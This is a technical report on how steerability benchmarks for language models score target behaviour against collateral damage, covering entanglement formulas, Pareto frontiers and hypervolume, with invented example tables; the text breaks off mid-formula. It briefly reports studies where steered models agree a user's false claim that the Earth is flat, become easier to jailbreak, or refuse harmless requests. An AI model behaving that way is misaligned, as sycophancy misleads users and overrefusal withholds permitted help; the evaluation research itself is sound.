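# Scoring rules for steerability benchmarks that penalize collateral damage

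## What does a steerability benchmark measure, and what can steering damage?

A steerability benchmark is a standard test of how well people can steer a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, toward behaviour they choose. The target may be a value such as honesty, a persona, a tone of voice, or a concept that should appear in the text. Steering usually has side effects. A model steered to be friendlier may also become less accurate, and one steered toward a topic may keep returning to it instead of answering the question. Some benchmarks measure only how strongly the target behaviour appears. Those that also measure side effects need a scoring rule, a procedure that combines several measurements into a verdict or a ranking.

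Suppose a company runs an advice service on a language model and wants the replies to show more empathy. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) gives an example of the damage this can cause. A user writes that they feel down about everything lately and that they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warmer model says how sorry it is that they feel that way and then agrees that the Earth is flat. A test of empathy alone would give the warmer model's reply a high mark despite the factual error.

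### Three ways to steer

The easiest way to meet the company's request is prompting, in which the company adds an instruction to the text the model reads before it answers, without changing the model.

Fine-tuning trains a model further on examples of the wanted behaviour, which changes its parameters, the numbers it learned in training. Ibrahim and colleagues took real chatbot conversations, rewrote each reply to be warmer while trying to keep the content the same, and fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations.

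Activation steering changes the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing a text. A common method is to average the activations over texts that show the target, subtract the average over texts that do not, and add a multiple of the difference to the model's activations as it writes. If *h* is an activation and *w* is the difference vector, the steered activation is *h* + α*w*, where the user sets the multiplier α.

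How well a family of steering methods works depends a good deal on the model. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) steered eight open-weight models toward fifteen values, including empathy, honesty and creativity, and counted how often the requested value appeared in replies to 6,360 prompts about political issues. For the version of OLMo-2 trained to follow instructions, the value's average rate of appearance was 2.7% without steering, 53.8% with a prompt, 3.9% with fine-tuning and 56.4% with both. Prompting barely changed the rate for the base version of Llama 3.1, which has had no such training (1.4% before, 1.2% after). Fine-tuning raised it to 8.8%, and the two together raised it to 27.4%.

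### Strength and operating point

Most methods let the user adjust the size of the intervention, which is called the steering strength. For activation steering, it is the multiplier α. Fine-tuning has rougher equivalents, such as the number of passes over the training data. Ibrahim and colleagues tested the five models after the second pass because warmth rose sharply over the first two passes and then levelled off. With prompts, the strength depends on the wording. *VALUEFLOW* (2026), which tests whether models can adjust the intensity of a value, uses four grades from "strongly rejects" to "strongly values" and compares each reply with the one the model gives without steering.

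Strength settings aren't comparable across steering methods. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, searched for the best setting of each method on one small model and found 0.8 for one activation method, 2 for another and 14 for a third. Comparing methods at strength 2 would test some where they have little effect and others far past their useful range.

Stronger steering usually produces more of the target behavior, but past some point it also does more damage. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that stronger activation steering tended to raise the score for the requested concept, but that beyond a certain range the model followed its instructions less well and wrote less fluently. Yang and colleagues saw the same general pattern across many more methods and side effects, except that some weak interventions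 improved off-target results. When they reversed the steering direction, those gains vanished or turned into losses, so the gains probably came from the particular direction and would not have come from a small random change.

A benchmark that reports one score per method therefore has to pick an operating point, the single strength used for the final score. The usual precaution is to choose the strength on one set of prompts and score it on another, because the strength that looks best on any one set does so partly by luck. Xu and colleagues search on a validation set and report results from a separate test set. In *AXBENCH*, a benchmark that covers all three families, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) choose the strength on half of the instructions and score it on the other half. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) selects the strength under a constraint on the model's capabilities, then confirms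 the result on held-out data. Yang and colleagues choose each method's setting on the full set of evaluation prompts and acknowledge that this may somewhat inflate the methods' scores.

### What steering can damage

The rest of this report uses three quantities. The target score, T, measures how fully the requested behaviour appears, from 0 (absent) to 1 (complete). Retained performance, R, is the steered model's performance on everything the user did not ask to change, divided by the unsteered model's. Collateral damage, D, is the fraction of that performance lost, so D = 1 − R. If a model answers 80% of off-target questions correctly before steering and 60% afterwards, R is 0.60/0.80 = 0.75 and D is 0.25. If weak steering improves off-target performance, R rises above 1 and D falls below 0.

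T is less reliable than a number between 0 and 1 suggests, because a person, or more often another model, has to judge whether a reply shows the value. *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a classifier that compares a sentence with one of the values in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, such as benevolence, and returns 1 for aligned, 0 for neutral and −1 for opposed. The study counts the value as present only when the classifier returns 1, so it treats neutral and opposed sentences the same. Arora and colleagues had people check the labels that a language model had assigned to their training data. The checkers confirmed about 77% of the labels on average, but only 38% of the "empathy" labels. The study suggests the likely reason is that people expect empathy from every chatbot and mark it only when a reply is unusually empathetic.

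R depends on what the benchmark tests. The tests for changes outside the target form the off-target battery, which varies widely between benchmarks. Yang and colleagues test fluency, relevance to the instruction, language understanding, general knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness, and how the model handles harmful requests. An earlier benchmark, SteeringSafety, concentrates on safety. Resources also limit testing, so Yang and colleagues ran the less resource-intensive tests on all 500 target concepts and the more intensive ones on 50.

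The warmth experiment shows how much the damage a benchmark detects depends on its test battery. On MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the warm models did about as well as the originals, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 percentage points on MMLU. A company that ran only these two tests would have concluded that warmth did almost no damage. On four other question sets, Ibrahim and colleagues found that error rates rose by 8.6 points for medical questions, 8.4 for questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 for conspiracy theories and 4.9 for trivia. The average gap between warm and original models was 7.4 points, and it widened to 11.9 when the user's message expressed sadness, the kind of message that matters most for an advice service.

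The study's control suggests that fine-tuning alone did not cause the rise in errors. Ibrahim's group trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, terse style, and the changes in error rate ranged from a rise of 3 points to a fall of 13. The group acknowledges that warm and cold replies may differ in ways other than warmth.

It is less clear whether steering a model toward warmth damages safety. Ibrahim and colleagues found that warm and original models refused harmful requests from the AdvBench dataset at similar rates. Arora and colleagues, also using AdvBench requests, found that models refused more often after being steered toward empathy. By contrast, *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) reports that warmth fine-tuning made models easier to jailbreak, that is, to talk out of their safety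 training. These results do not strictly contradict one another, because the training data and methods differ, and resisting a jailbreak is harder than refusing a plain request. Cheung and Yang ask whether the weakness comes from empathy itself or from how researchers build the training data. Until that is settled, the claim that warmth damages safety applies only to particular methods and tests.

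Steering toward one value can also move other values. In experiments by Arora and colleagues, models steered toward creativity complied with harmful requests more often than models steered toward violence or deception, and steering toward any of the fifteen values made the models more validating toward the user. MMLU and GSM8K scores barely moved. *Steering Geometry* (2026) compares families of steering methods and finds that some match the others in target accuracy but shift related values unpredictably. It leaves for future work the question of whether steering toward politeness might suppress honesty.

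Not all of these shifts are losses. More refusals, for example, may be good or bad depending on the requests. The term "collateral damage" fits best when a shift is clearly harmful. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) uses it in roughly that sense, to mean the harm a steering method does to competencies unrelated to its target.

### Requested and unrequested change

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, represent both sorts of change geometrically. They asked models to rewrite texts, with requests such as "make this harder to read and a little longer", and measured each text's reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Each attribute is scaled from 0 to 1, so a text is a point in a four-dimensional space. The source text is at z₀, the user's requested point is z\*, and the model's rewrite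 is at ẑ. The steering error is the straight-line distance between z\* and ẑ.

That distance has two parts. The part along the line from z₀ to z\* shows whether the model went too far or fell short, and dividing it by the length of the requested move gives the miscalibration. The part at right angles to that line is the side effect. Dividing it by the distance the text actually moved gives a score from 0, when the text moved only along the line, to 1, when it moved only at right angles to it. A rewrite that moves as far sideways as it does toward the target scores 1/√2, or about 0.71.

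The median for Llama-3.3-70B, the best of the Llama models on this measure, was 0.718, so its typical rewrite moved slightly further in unrequested directions than in the requested one. Larger models came closer to the requested amount of change, with median miscalibration falling from 0.667 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama to 0.455 for one with 70 billion, but they were hardly better at leaving other attributes unchanged. When asked only to make a text harder to read, models tended to make it more formal as well. Chang and colleagues argue that a one-dimensional score, which many evaluations use, can hide such shifts entirely.

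A score for side effects alone would be no better, because a model could avoid them without any steering by returning the source text unchanged. In one of their tests, an 8-billion-parameter Llama did this in 135 of 1,024 cases.

### Three choices, and an invented example

A scoring rule therefore has to specify which side effects count, at what steering strength to score each method, and how to combine the measurements. Two benchmarks can test the same methods on the same model and still rank different methods first because their rules differ on one of these choices.

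The example below illustrates the consequences with invented methods and figures. Methods A, B and C each have a weak, a medium and a strong setting. Each cell gives the pair (T, R), where R summarizes a whole battery of off-target tests in one number.

| Method (invented) | Weak steering | Medium steering | Strong steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.30, 0.99) | (0.40, 0.98) | (0.45, 0.96) |
| B | (0.50, 0.90) | (0.65, 0.80) | (0.72, 0.68) |
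| C | (0.60, 0.75) | (0.85, 0.60) | (0.95, 0.30) |

Method A steers only modestly and does almost no damage. Method C achieves almost everything the user asked for but badly damages much of the rest, and B falls between them. In every row, T rises and R falls as the steering gets stronger, which is the usual pattern in the real experiments. The labels "weak" and "strong" are relative to each method. For example, C has a higher target score on its weak setting (0.60) than A has on its strong one (0.45).

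The simplest scoring rule uses only T. Each method is then scored at its strong setting, because T is highest there for all three. C comes first with 0.95, B second with 0.72 and A third with 0.45. The collateral damage at those settings is 0.70 for C, 0.32 for B and 0.04 for A, so in this example the methods with higher target scores also do more damage. Because the rule ignores R, C would still rank first if its R were 0.99 or 0.01. Its actual R of 0.30 means that the model has lost 70% of its off-target performance. A model that answered 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly before steering would now answer 24% correctly, about what it would get by guessing.

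## Which side effects should count, and how are many of them combined?

Adding R to the rule would expose method C's losses only where the off-target battery measures them. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) suppressed the tendency of three small models to refuse harmful requests and then tested what else had changed. Scores typically moved by 0.9 percentage points on reasoning tests and by 12.9 on tests of social behaviour, such as whether the model agrees with users uncritically or tries to keep them talking. The reasoning tests alone would have missed most of the change, like MMLU and GSM8K in the warmth experiment.

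### Unrelated abilities and closely related ones

*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) defines "specificity" as the extent to which steering changes only its target, and divides it into three kinds. Its main example is steering against overrefusal, the habit of refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. This steering has general specificity if it preserves the model's unrelated abilities, which the paper tests with fluency, MMLU and GSM8K. It has control specificity if it preserves closely related behaviour, here the refusal to explain how to make a bomb. It has robust specificity if that behaviour also holds when conditions change, such as when a jailbreak prompt is placed before the bomb request.

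The same division works for targets unrelated to refusal. In a second experiment, Goyal and Daumé steered models to follow a supplied document when it contradicts what they learned in training. The control property was the ability to answer correctly from memory without a document, and the robustness test added irrelevant or misleading documents.

In both experiments, steering left general abilities and control properties largely intact, but robustness consistently fell. A benchmark could therefore pass or fail the same steered model depending on which kind of specificity it tested. Of the twelve earlier steering papers Goyal and Daumé checked, eight tested general specificity, two tested control specificity and none tested robustness. Three tested nothing outside the target. AXBENCH is among the eight, but Yang and colleagues point out that its side-effect tests cover only instruction following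 and fluency.

Testing control specificity requires naming the related behaviours in advance, and they are hard to guess. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) listed 67 behaviours, including concision, thoroughness and taking the initiative. On each of three models, they steered the 47 to 52 behaviours that responded reliably and had an LLM judge (a language model that grades replies against a written rubric) score the results on all 67. Steering one behaviour significantly changed about 22 to 33 others, depending on the model.

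The effect of steering one behaviour on another does not reliably predict the effect in the opposite direction. On Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Between 18% and 26% of the pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other had effects with opposite signs.

Ong and colleagues found that similarity in direction between steering vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects, although researchers sometimes assume that similar vectors have similar effects. A vector's dissimilarity to the refusal vector was no evidence that steering with it would leave refusal intact. Their own forecasting method, which needs only text from the unsteered model, correctly predicted whether a behaviour would rise or fall in 68% to 78% of the cases it flagged as major. That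 is accurate enough to help a benchmark's designers choose tests, but they would still have to run them.

### From 18 datasets to two numbers

SteeringSafety is one of the broader tests of safety. It uses 18 datasets to cover nine "perspectives": refusal, explicit and implicit bias, two kinds of hallucination, social behaviours, reasoning, epistemic integrity (honesty and factual accuracy) and normative judgment (moral and political questions). Siu and colleagues steered three main models, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, toward five targets: less refusal, less of each kind of bias and less of each kind of hallucination.

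The comparison covered five activation steering methods, all of which derive a direction in activation space from contrasting examples. DIM and ACE remove the part of each activation that lies along the direction, and ACE then resets that part to a baseline level. CAA, PCA and LAT add a multiple of the direction. A filter first discarded settings that changed the model's output on ordinary instructions too much, and the operating point was the remaining setting with the best validation score.

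Two formulas turn the results into scores. If y is the unsteered model's score on a dataset, from 0 to 1, and y′ is the steered model's score, then:

Effectiveness = average over target datasets of (y′ − y) / (1 − y)

Entanglement = √[average over off-target datasets of (y′ − y)²]

The denominator in the first formula, 1 − y, is the headroom, or the most the score could still rise. A method that raises a score from 0.90 to 0.95 gains half of the headroom, so its effectiveness is 0.5. The same gain from 0.40 to 0.45 is only a twelfth of the headroom, so the effectiveness is 0.083. Siu and colleagues divide by the headroom because improvement is harder when a model already does well.

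The study measures entanglement as raw changes in test scores, without dividing by headroom. The stated reason is that dividing would make a change of one percentage point on a test with a 99% baseline count as much as a change of 100 points on a test with a baseline of zero. Raw changes let readers judge the practical size of a side effect. But they put entanglement and effectiveness in different units, which matters when the study divides effectiveness by entanglement.

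Raw changes also have a drawback, because they ignore how high the score was before steering. A fall from 0.80 to 0.60 and a fall from 0.30 to 0.10 contribute equally to entanglement. Collateral damage D divides the loss by the unsteered score, so it is 0.25 in the first case and 0.67 in the second.

Steering can also look safer than it is when the unsteered model already does badly on a test. On LongBench v2, a four-option test of reasoning about long documents, the unsteered Llama model scored 0.261, barely above the 0.25 expected from guessing. Siu and colleagues found little entanglement there and suggest that directions extracted from short prompts may not apply to long texts. They may be right, but a model that scores near chance also has little room to get worse. In an extreme case, Goyal and Daumé's unsteered Gemma model scored 0.00 on GSM8K, mainly because it ignored the required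 answer format, so the official score could not have shown any loss from steering. More lenient marking showed no clear loss.

The entanglement formula also gives every dataset equal weight, although the perspectives have unequal numbers of datasets, with four for social behaviours and one for refusal. If someone steers a model against bias, a shift of 0.10 on each of the four social datasets adds four times as much to the sum of squares as a shift of 0.10 on refusal. A designer who thinks refusal matters more than flattery would have to set the weights explicitly.

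### Improvements, losses and political views

Squaring removes the sign of a change. A gain of 0.10 and a loss of 0.10 both become 0.01, so off-target improvements raise the entanglement score just as damage does. For example, PCA and CAA both reduced how often Llama-3.1-8B made up facts. PCA also reduced contradictions of the text the user supplied, while CAA increased them. Most users would want PCA's side effect, but it still counts as drift in the entanglement score.

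Siu and colleagues therefore went back and separated the two. They gave every off-target change a sign, with negative meaning harmful, and calculated one sum of squares for the harmful changes and another for the beneficial ones. After dividing both by the total number of off-target datasets, they had an exact split:

Entanglement² = Harm² + Benefit²

Of 990 changes, 515 were harmful, 343 were beneficial and 132 were zero. Harmful changes were only 60% of the non-zero changes but made up 84.3% of squared entanglement, so they must have been larger on average, by a factor of nearly two if every change has equal weight. Leaving out the beneficial changes would lower the unsquared entanglement score by only about 8%, because the square root of 0.843 is 0.918.

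On average, the unsigned score is a reasonable stand-in for harm, but it can mislead in individual comparisons. Suppressing refusal moved epistemic integrity by 6.6 points, and most of that was improvement (a harm component of 3.6 and a benefit component of 5.5). Steering against bias moved normative judgment by 3.4 points, nearly all of it harmful (3.3). The first side effect has almost twice the entanglement of the second but about the same harm. When Siu and colleagues ranked methods by harm alone, the most and least entangling methods stayed the same in two cases out of three. The signed figures are therefore worth checking when using the benchmark to choose a method.

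Political views do not fit this scheme because neither a leftward nor a rightward shift is clearly harmful, and the signed analysis leaves them out. The test asks the model to agree with either a left-leaning or a right-leaning opinion and records how often it chooses the left-leaning one. Depending on the model, hallucination steering produced shifts ranging from 25% to the right to 28% to the left. A signed average of these two would be a 1.5% shift to the left, which would hide two large changes. The unsigned measure is better here because a user who asked for fewer hallucinations did not ask for a political shift in either direction. A benchmark could instead measure how far the steered model is from an even split between left and right, but its designers would have to defend an even split as the correct result.

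Even the size of a political shift depends on how the answers are scored. SteeringSafety normally looks for the letter of the chosen option in the model's reply. In the standard experiments, Llama-3.1-8B failed to give a valid option on two-thirds of the political questions. Counting those replies as "not left-leaning" would have recorded formatting failures as changes of opinion, so Siu and colleagues instead compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the two options. They kept the ordinary method for the other datasets because they considered an invalid answer a practical failure in itself. Both decisions are defensible, but they measure different kinds of damage, since only the second counts invalid answers as failures.

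### One large loss or many small ones

Even with agreed tests and signs, the benchmark has to combine many changes into one number. A plain average of the absolute changes treats ten losses of 0.01 as equal to one loss of 0.10. The root mean square, which SteeringSafety uses, squares each change, averages the squares and takes the square root, so large changes count for more. A worst-case rule keeps only the largest change. The table applies all three to nine invented tests.

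| Result on nine tests (invented) | Signed average | Average absolute change | Root mean square | Largest absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One falls by 0.40, eight stay the same | −0.044 | 0.044 | 0.133 | 0.400 |
| All nine fall by 0.133 | −0.133 | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.133 |
| One rises by 0.40, eight stay the same | +0.044 | 0.044 | 0.133 | 0.400 |

The root mean square is the same in every row. The average absolute change is three times as large for the model that lost a little everywhere as for the model with one large loss. The largest change is three times as large for the model with one large loss. Only the signed average distinguishes the model in the last row, which improved, from the model in the first row.

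The right rule depends on whether a good result on one test can make up for a bad one on another. A company that runs an advice service may reasonably accept slightly worse trivia answers and slightly clumsier prose in exchange for more empathy. But if the one large loss is on medical questions, the company should look at the largest loss, because eight unchanged scores elsewhere do not help the person who gets the wrong advice.

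Averages are also easy to dilute. Method B's medium setting has a retained performance of 0.80. Suppose this is the average of four tests, and someone adds ten tests that steering does not affect. R rises to 0.94, close to the 0.96 of method A's strong setting, although B does exactly as much damage as before. The root mean square also falls, to a little over half its former value, but the largest loss does not change.

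The worst-case rule is sensitive to noise. Five of SteeringSafety's datasets have only about 110 prompts each. Suppose steering changes the answers to ten of those prompts, and each change is equally likely to be for better or worse. The change in score then has a standard deviation of about 0.03. If nine tests are equally noisy and independent, at least one will show a change of more than 0.05 about 60% of the time, even though steering does no systematic harm. With 67 such tests, at least one change that large is almost certain. A benchmark that scores methods by their largest loss should therefore use a fairly short list of tests, fixed in advance, with plenty of prompts in each.

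Noise also inflates the root mean square, because squared errors cannot cancel out. Four of the five small datasets measure social behaviours. On these four, Siu and colleagues report 12.9 points under refusal steering, which is far too large for noise to explain. The 4.2 points under hallucination steering and 3.7 under bias steering are not so far above what ten random changes per test would produce. An LLM judge scored these tests, and Siu and colleagues advise treating the results as trends rather than precise measurements.

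Ong and colleagues deal with noise by setting every statistically insignificant change to zero. As a check, they steered in random directions, which moved scores by only about 0.007 on the judge's scale of 1 to 4. But their experiment could not detect effects smaller than about 0.10 to 0.12, so a steering method that did slightly less damage than that to every behaviour would be scored as doing none.

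### The same change counted several times

Adding tests does not always add information. When Ong and colleagues analysed all their side effects together, a single pattern explained about 64% of the variance on all three models. The pattern ranged from replies becoming terse to replies becoming more elaborate, with more initiative, deeper explanations and more step-by-step guidance. The full table of side effects effectively had fewer than five independent dimensions, compared with 23 to 26 when the researchers shuffled the data.

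A battery can easily count this pattern many times. Suppose it has ten tests, of which five measure some aspect of elaboration and one measures safety. If steering moves these six by 0.20 and leaves the other four unchanged, the root mean square is 0.155, and elaboration accounts for five-sixths of the sum of squares. If the designers merged the five elaboration tests into one, the same replies would give a root mean square of 0.115, and elaboration and safety would contribute equally.

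Some users would also welcome more elaboration, which is the dominant pattern in the measurements. A student may want longer explanations and a programmer may want shorter ones, so, as with political views, it is hard to say which direction of change should count as damage.

We cannot conclude that five tests are enough, because about half of the significant side effects remained largely unchanged after Ong and colleagues removed the dominant pattern, and safety-related behaviours followed quite different patterns in different model families. A sensible battery would group tests whose results move together, weight each group equally, and keep the safety tests separate even if they add little to the overall variance.

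### Distance from the requested text

Chang and colleagues combine requested and unrequested changes in a single score, without a separate battery of tests. Their steering error is the distance from the requested point z\* to the rewrite ẑ. If the rewrite misses the requested amount of change by *a* and drifts sideways by *s*, the error is √(*a*² + *s*²), so falling short by 0.1 counts as much as drifting sideways by 0.1. How much each attribute counts relative to the others depends on its scaling. For each attribute, they set 0 and 1 at the ends of the middle 95% of their source texts. Fifty extra words would therefore count as a larger side effect if the source texts were more uniform in length.

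They tested each model with 32 requests on each of 64 source texts. The median error for Llama-3.3-70B was 0.452, against 0.770 for a baseline that chose the level of each attribute at random. Larger and newer models did not do meaningfully better, but the kind of request made a clear difference. The Llama model's error was 0.404 when a request followed the usual pattern, such as harder to read and more formal, and rose to 0.535 when it went against the pattern, such as harder to read but less formal. The researchers sampled combinations evenly because logs of real conversations contain few unusual ones, and a benchmark built from such logs could make models look more steerable than they are.

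In the same notation, the two partial scores introduced earlier are:

Miscalibration = *a* / ‖z\* − z₀‖

Orthogonality = *s* / ‖ẑ − z₀‖

Orthogonality is a proportion of the actual movement, so the median of 0.718 for Llama-3.3-70B does not show how far the texts drifted. The table gives three invented rewrites. In each, the user asked for a 0.40 increase in reading difficulty and no change in formality.

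| Rewrite (invented) | Change in difficulty | Change in formality | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | +0.30 | +0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Full | +0.40 | +0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| Barely changed | +0.01 | +0.02 | 0.39 | 0.98 | 0.89 |

The last rewrite has by far the worst orthogonality, although its formality moved only a tenth as far as in the full rewrite. Almost nobody would notice a drift of 0.02. It scores badly because the text hardly moved and the drift makes up two-thirds of that movement, which would look like a severe side effect on any measure of this type. If the model had changed nothing, orthogonality would be at its minimum, the best possible score. The score can therefore jump from nearly the worst value to the best when a tiny edit becomes no edit.

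In practice, Chang and colleagues sort movements into the grades used in their prompts before scoring, with cut points at 0, 0.2 and 0.5 in each direction. This does not solve the problem, because drifts of 0.02 and 0.19 get the same grade.

Because miscalibration and orthogonality are divided by different distances, both can also improve while the total error stays the same. For the request in the table, a rewrite that moves 0.10 in the requested direction and 0.15 sideways has an error of 0.34, as does one that moves 0.20 in the requested direction and 0.27 sideways. The second has lower miscalibration (0.50 against 0.75) and slightly lower orthogonality (0.80 against 0.83), but it drifts nearly twice as far sideways. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the normalization can have this effect, which may help explain why larger models did better on the parts without doing much better on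 the total.

Orthogonality remains useful for its original question, which is how much of a model's editing the user asked for. More detailed prompts reduced the median miscalibration of an 8-billion-parameter Llama from 0.667 to 0.444 but left its orthogonality high. Generating four rewrites and keeping the one with the lowest steering error brought its median orthogonality to 0.673, better than any model achieved with a single attempt. The small model could evidently produce cleaner rewrites but seldom did so on the first try. (Training on steering error also helped, though side effects remained.)

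The sideways distance *s* itself is a better measure for penalizing collateral damage, for the same reason Siu and colleagues give for not dividing entanglement. For the three rewrites in the table, *s* would be 0.10, 0.20 and 0.02, which matches how much formality changed in each.

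## Can trade-off curves and the areas under them rank methods?

The sideways distance *s*, like R, expresses the measured damage as one number, and benchmark designers still have to decide how to weigh that number against the target score. Trade-off curves let them postpone that decision. Testers run a method at several steering strengths and plot each result as a point, with T on the horizontal axis and R on the vertical one. Wu and colleagues draw such curves in AXBENCH, with one score for the concept and one for following the instruction. The curves show how much damage comes with each amount of steering, but often not which method is best.

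### Dominance and the Pareto frontier

One result dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The Pareto frontier is the set of results that no other result dominates. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) uses both ideas to compare language models on accuracy and efficiency, and proves that any finite set of models has exactly one frontier. People who disagree about how much damage matters will therefore draw the same frontier from the same measurements, which is its main advantage.

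B's medium setting (0.65, 0.80) dominates C's weak setting (0.60, 0.75), with a higher T and a higher R. In every other pair among the nine settings of methods A, B and C, the setting that steers more also does more damage. Eight of the nine settings are therefore on the frontier, and the comparison rules out only C's weak setting.

A company that knows how much steering it needs can use the frontier to choose a setting. If it needs a T of at least 0.40, A's medium setting does the least damage (R = 0.98). If it needs at least 0.60, that becomes B's medium setting (R = 0.80), and at 0.80 it becomes C's (R = 0.60). Each method is the best choice for some company, so the frontier gives no overall ranking. Counting each method's points on the frontier would not help, because a method tested at twenty strengths could easily have more of them than a method tested at three.

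A frontier settles a comparison when, for every setting of one method, the other method has a setting that dominates it. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) come close to this in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*. They trained a second model on a billion activations to learn what normal activations look like. After steering, they added noise to the activation and used the second model to remove it, which pulled the activation back toward normal values. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama and 500 steering directions, this correction moved the frontier between concept and fluency outward. On those two measures, there is little reason to steer without the correction, except to save computing.

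Comparing whole curves also removes the need to match strength settings. When Luo and colleagues steered a model toward an "evil" persona, a strength of 3.0 with the correction gave the same fluency score as a strength of 2.0 without it.

Luo and colleagues compared a method with an improved version of itself, but curves for unrelated methods are more likely to cross. In Yang and colleagues' tests, every activation steering method that achieved a higher target score than prompting also did more damage on average. This puts prompting on the frontier but does not show that it is better overall. In one test on the smaller of their two models, prompting raised the concept score by 0.96 points on a scale from 0 to 2, while an activation method called A-PSR raised it by 1.31. Someone who needs the larger effect may reasonably accept the extra damage.

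### How a curve can mislead

The choice of strengths can decide the result. If testers ran B only at its medium setting and C only at its weak one, B would dominate C, and they would not learn that C can reach a T of 0.85, well above B's highest.

A real difference between methods can also appear only at high steering strength. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) separates two effects of activation steering, turning the activation toward the target and changing its length. It tests four target levels of alignment with the steering direction. At the highest level, making the activation 20% longer gave the lowest perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) in every data split. A modest increase in length cut perplexity by a factor of up to 1.8 without much change in the target behaviour. This effect appeared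 mainly under strong steering, so a test that stopped at weak settings would have put the short and long versions on nearly the same curve.

Dominance is also fragile when scores are noisy. B's medium setting beats C's weak one by 0.05 on both measures. If those are the true differences and each score has an independent standard error of 0.03, a repeat of the experiment would show dominance only about 78% of the time. Splitting R into eight separate tests makes this worse. If B were truly ahead by 0.05 on all eight and on T, with the same noise in each score, it would come out ahead on all nine measures only about 32% of the time. With a long battery of tests, nearly every method therefore tends to end up on the frontier, even when some are truly worse on every measure.

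Averaging over targets can produce a curve that describes none of them. Suppose a method is tested on two targets. The first is best steered at strength 2, where T and R are both 0.90; at strength 6, T is still 0.90 but R drops to 0.10. For the second, strength 2 has almost no effect (T = 0.10, R = 1.00), and strength 6 is best, with both at 0.90. The averages for (T, R) are (0.50, 0.95) at strength 2 and (0.90, 0.50) at strength 6, which looks like a severe trade-off. But a user who could set the strength separately for each target would get 0.90 on both measures. The averaged curve would be the right one if the user had to choose a single strength for all targets.

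A smooth average curve can also hide differences between individual prompts. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, notes that steering vectors that help on average often have little effect on some prompts and push others in the wrong direction.

Finally, the vertical axis has to measure real damage. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) found in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* that activation steering strong enough to produce a requested concept often made models repeat themselves. Repetitive text can have low perplexity because it is easy to predict, so a model stuck in a loop can appear among the least damaged. The proportion of distinct words in a reply, which is much simpler to calculate, matched an LLM judge's fluency scores more closely than perplexity did.

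### A test of where to steer

*Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example in which the leader on the frontier depends on how damage is measured. Most activation steering changes the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Izawa and colleagues suspected that this also amplifies information unrelated to the target, so they traced personas back to three attention heads, small components within a layer, and steered only those.

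They compared the three heads with four other places to steer: two points in the residual stream, the output of the whole attention layer, and a larger group of heads, some of which pushed against the persona. The test covered six personas (evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser") on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used steering both to amplify each trait under neutral instructions and to suppress it when the instructions asked for it.

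An LLM judge scored each reply from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. In one example, the researchers told a Qwen model to be humorous, asked it about recycling, and then steered it toward even more humour. Without steering, the reply scored 87.9 for humour and 78.3 for coherence. At strength 1.0, humour rose to 91.2 and coherence fell to 45.6. At strength 2.5, the reply was little more than the word "like" and scored 55.9 for humour and 0.3 for coherence. A curve drawn from these replies bends back on itself, because replies past strength 1.0 score worse on both measures than the reply at 1.0.

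The table shows which steering location had the best frontier on each measure of damage. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, such as to use a required format.

| Trait score against | Suppressing a trait | Amplifying a trait |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Three heads | Three heads in most cases |
| Perplexity | Three heads in most cases | Three heads in most cases |
| MMLU | Three heads | Residual stream, at least for some harmful traits |
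| IFEval | Three heads | Residual stream, at least for some harmful traits |

The choice between steering the heads and steering the residual stream is easy for suppression. For amplification, it depends on the metric, because steering the heads usually does better on coherence but steering the residual stream might do better on MMLU. The paper is inconsistent about how often the residual stream has this advantage. Its main text says the advantage is occasional and limited to harmful traits, but its appendix captions describe it as the general pattern for amplification.

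The MMLU result deserves little weight in any case. In an earlier test on the residual stream, steering changed MMLU scores by at most 0.5% for every persona except hallucination, even at strengths where the replies no longer made sense. When a measure barely changes despite obvious damage, small random differences can decide which method scores best.

### From a curve to an area

When curves cross, a benchmark can still get a ranking by measuring the area under each one. The standard version is the hypervolume, the area of outcomes that a method's results dominate, measured from a chosen reference point. With three or more measures, the area becomes a volume. If T starts from 0 and R starts from a reference value *r*, each setting covers a rectangle, and the score is the area the rectangles cover together:

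Hypervolume = area of the union of all rectangles [0, Tᵢ] × [*r*, Rᵢ]

Overlapping parts count once, and settings with R below *r* count for nothing. When R falls as T rises, the calculation is a sum of vertical strips:

Hypervolume = T₁(R₁ − *r*) + (T₂ − T₁)(R₂ − *r*) + (T₃ − T₂)(R₃ − *r*)

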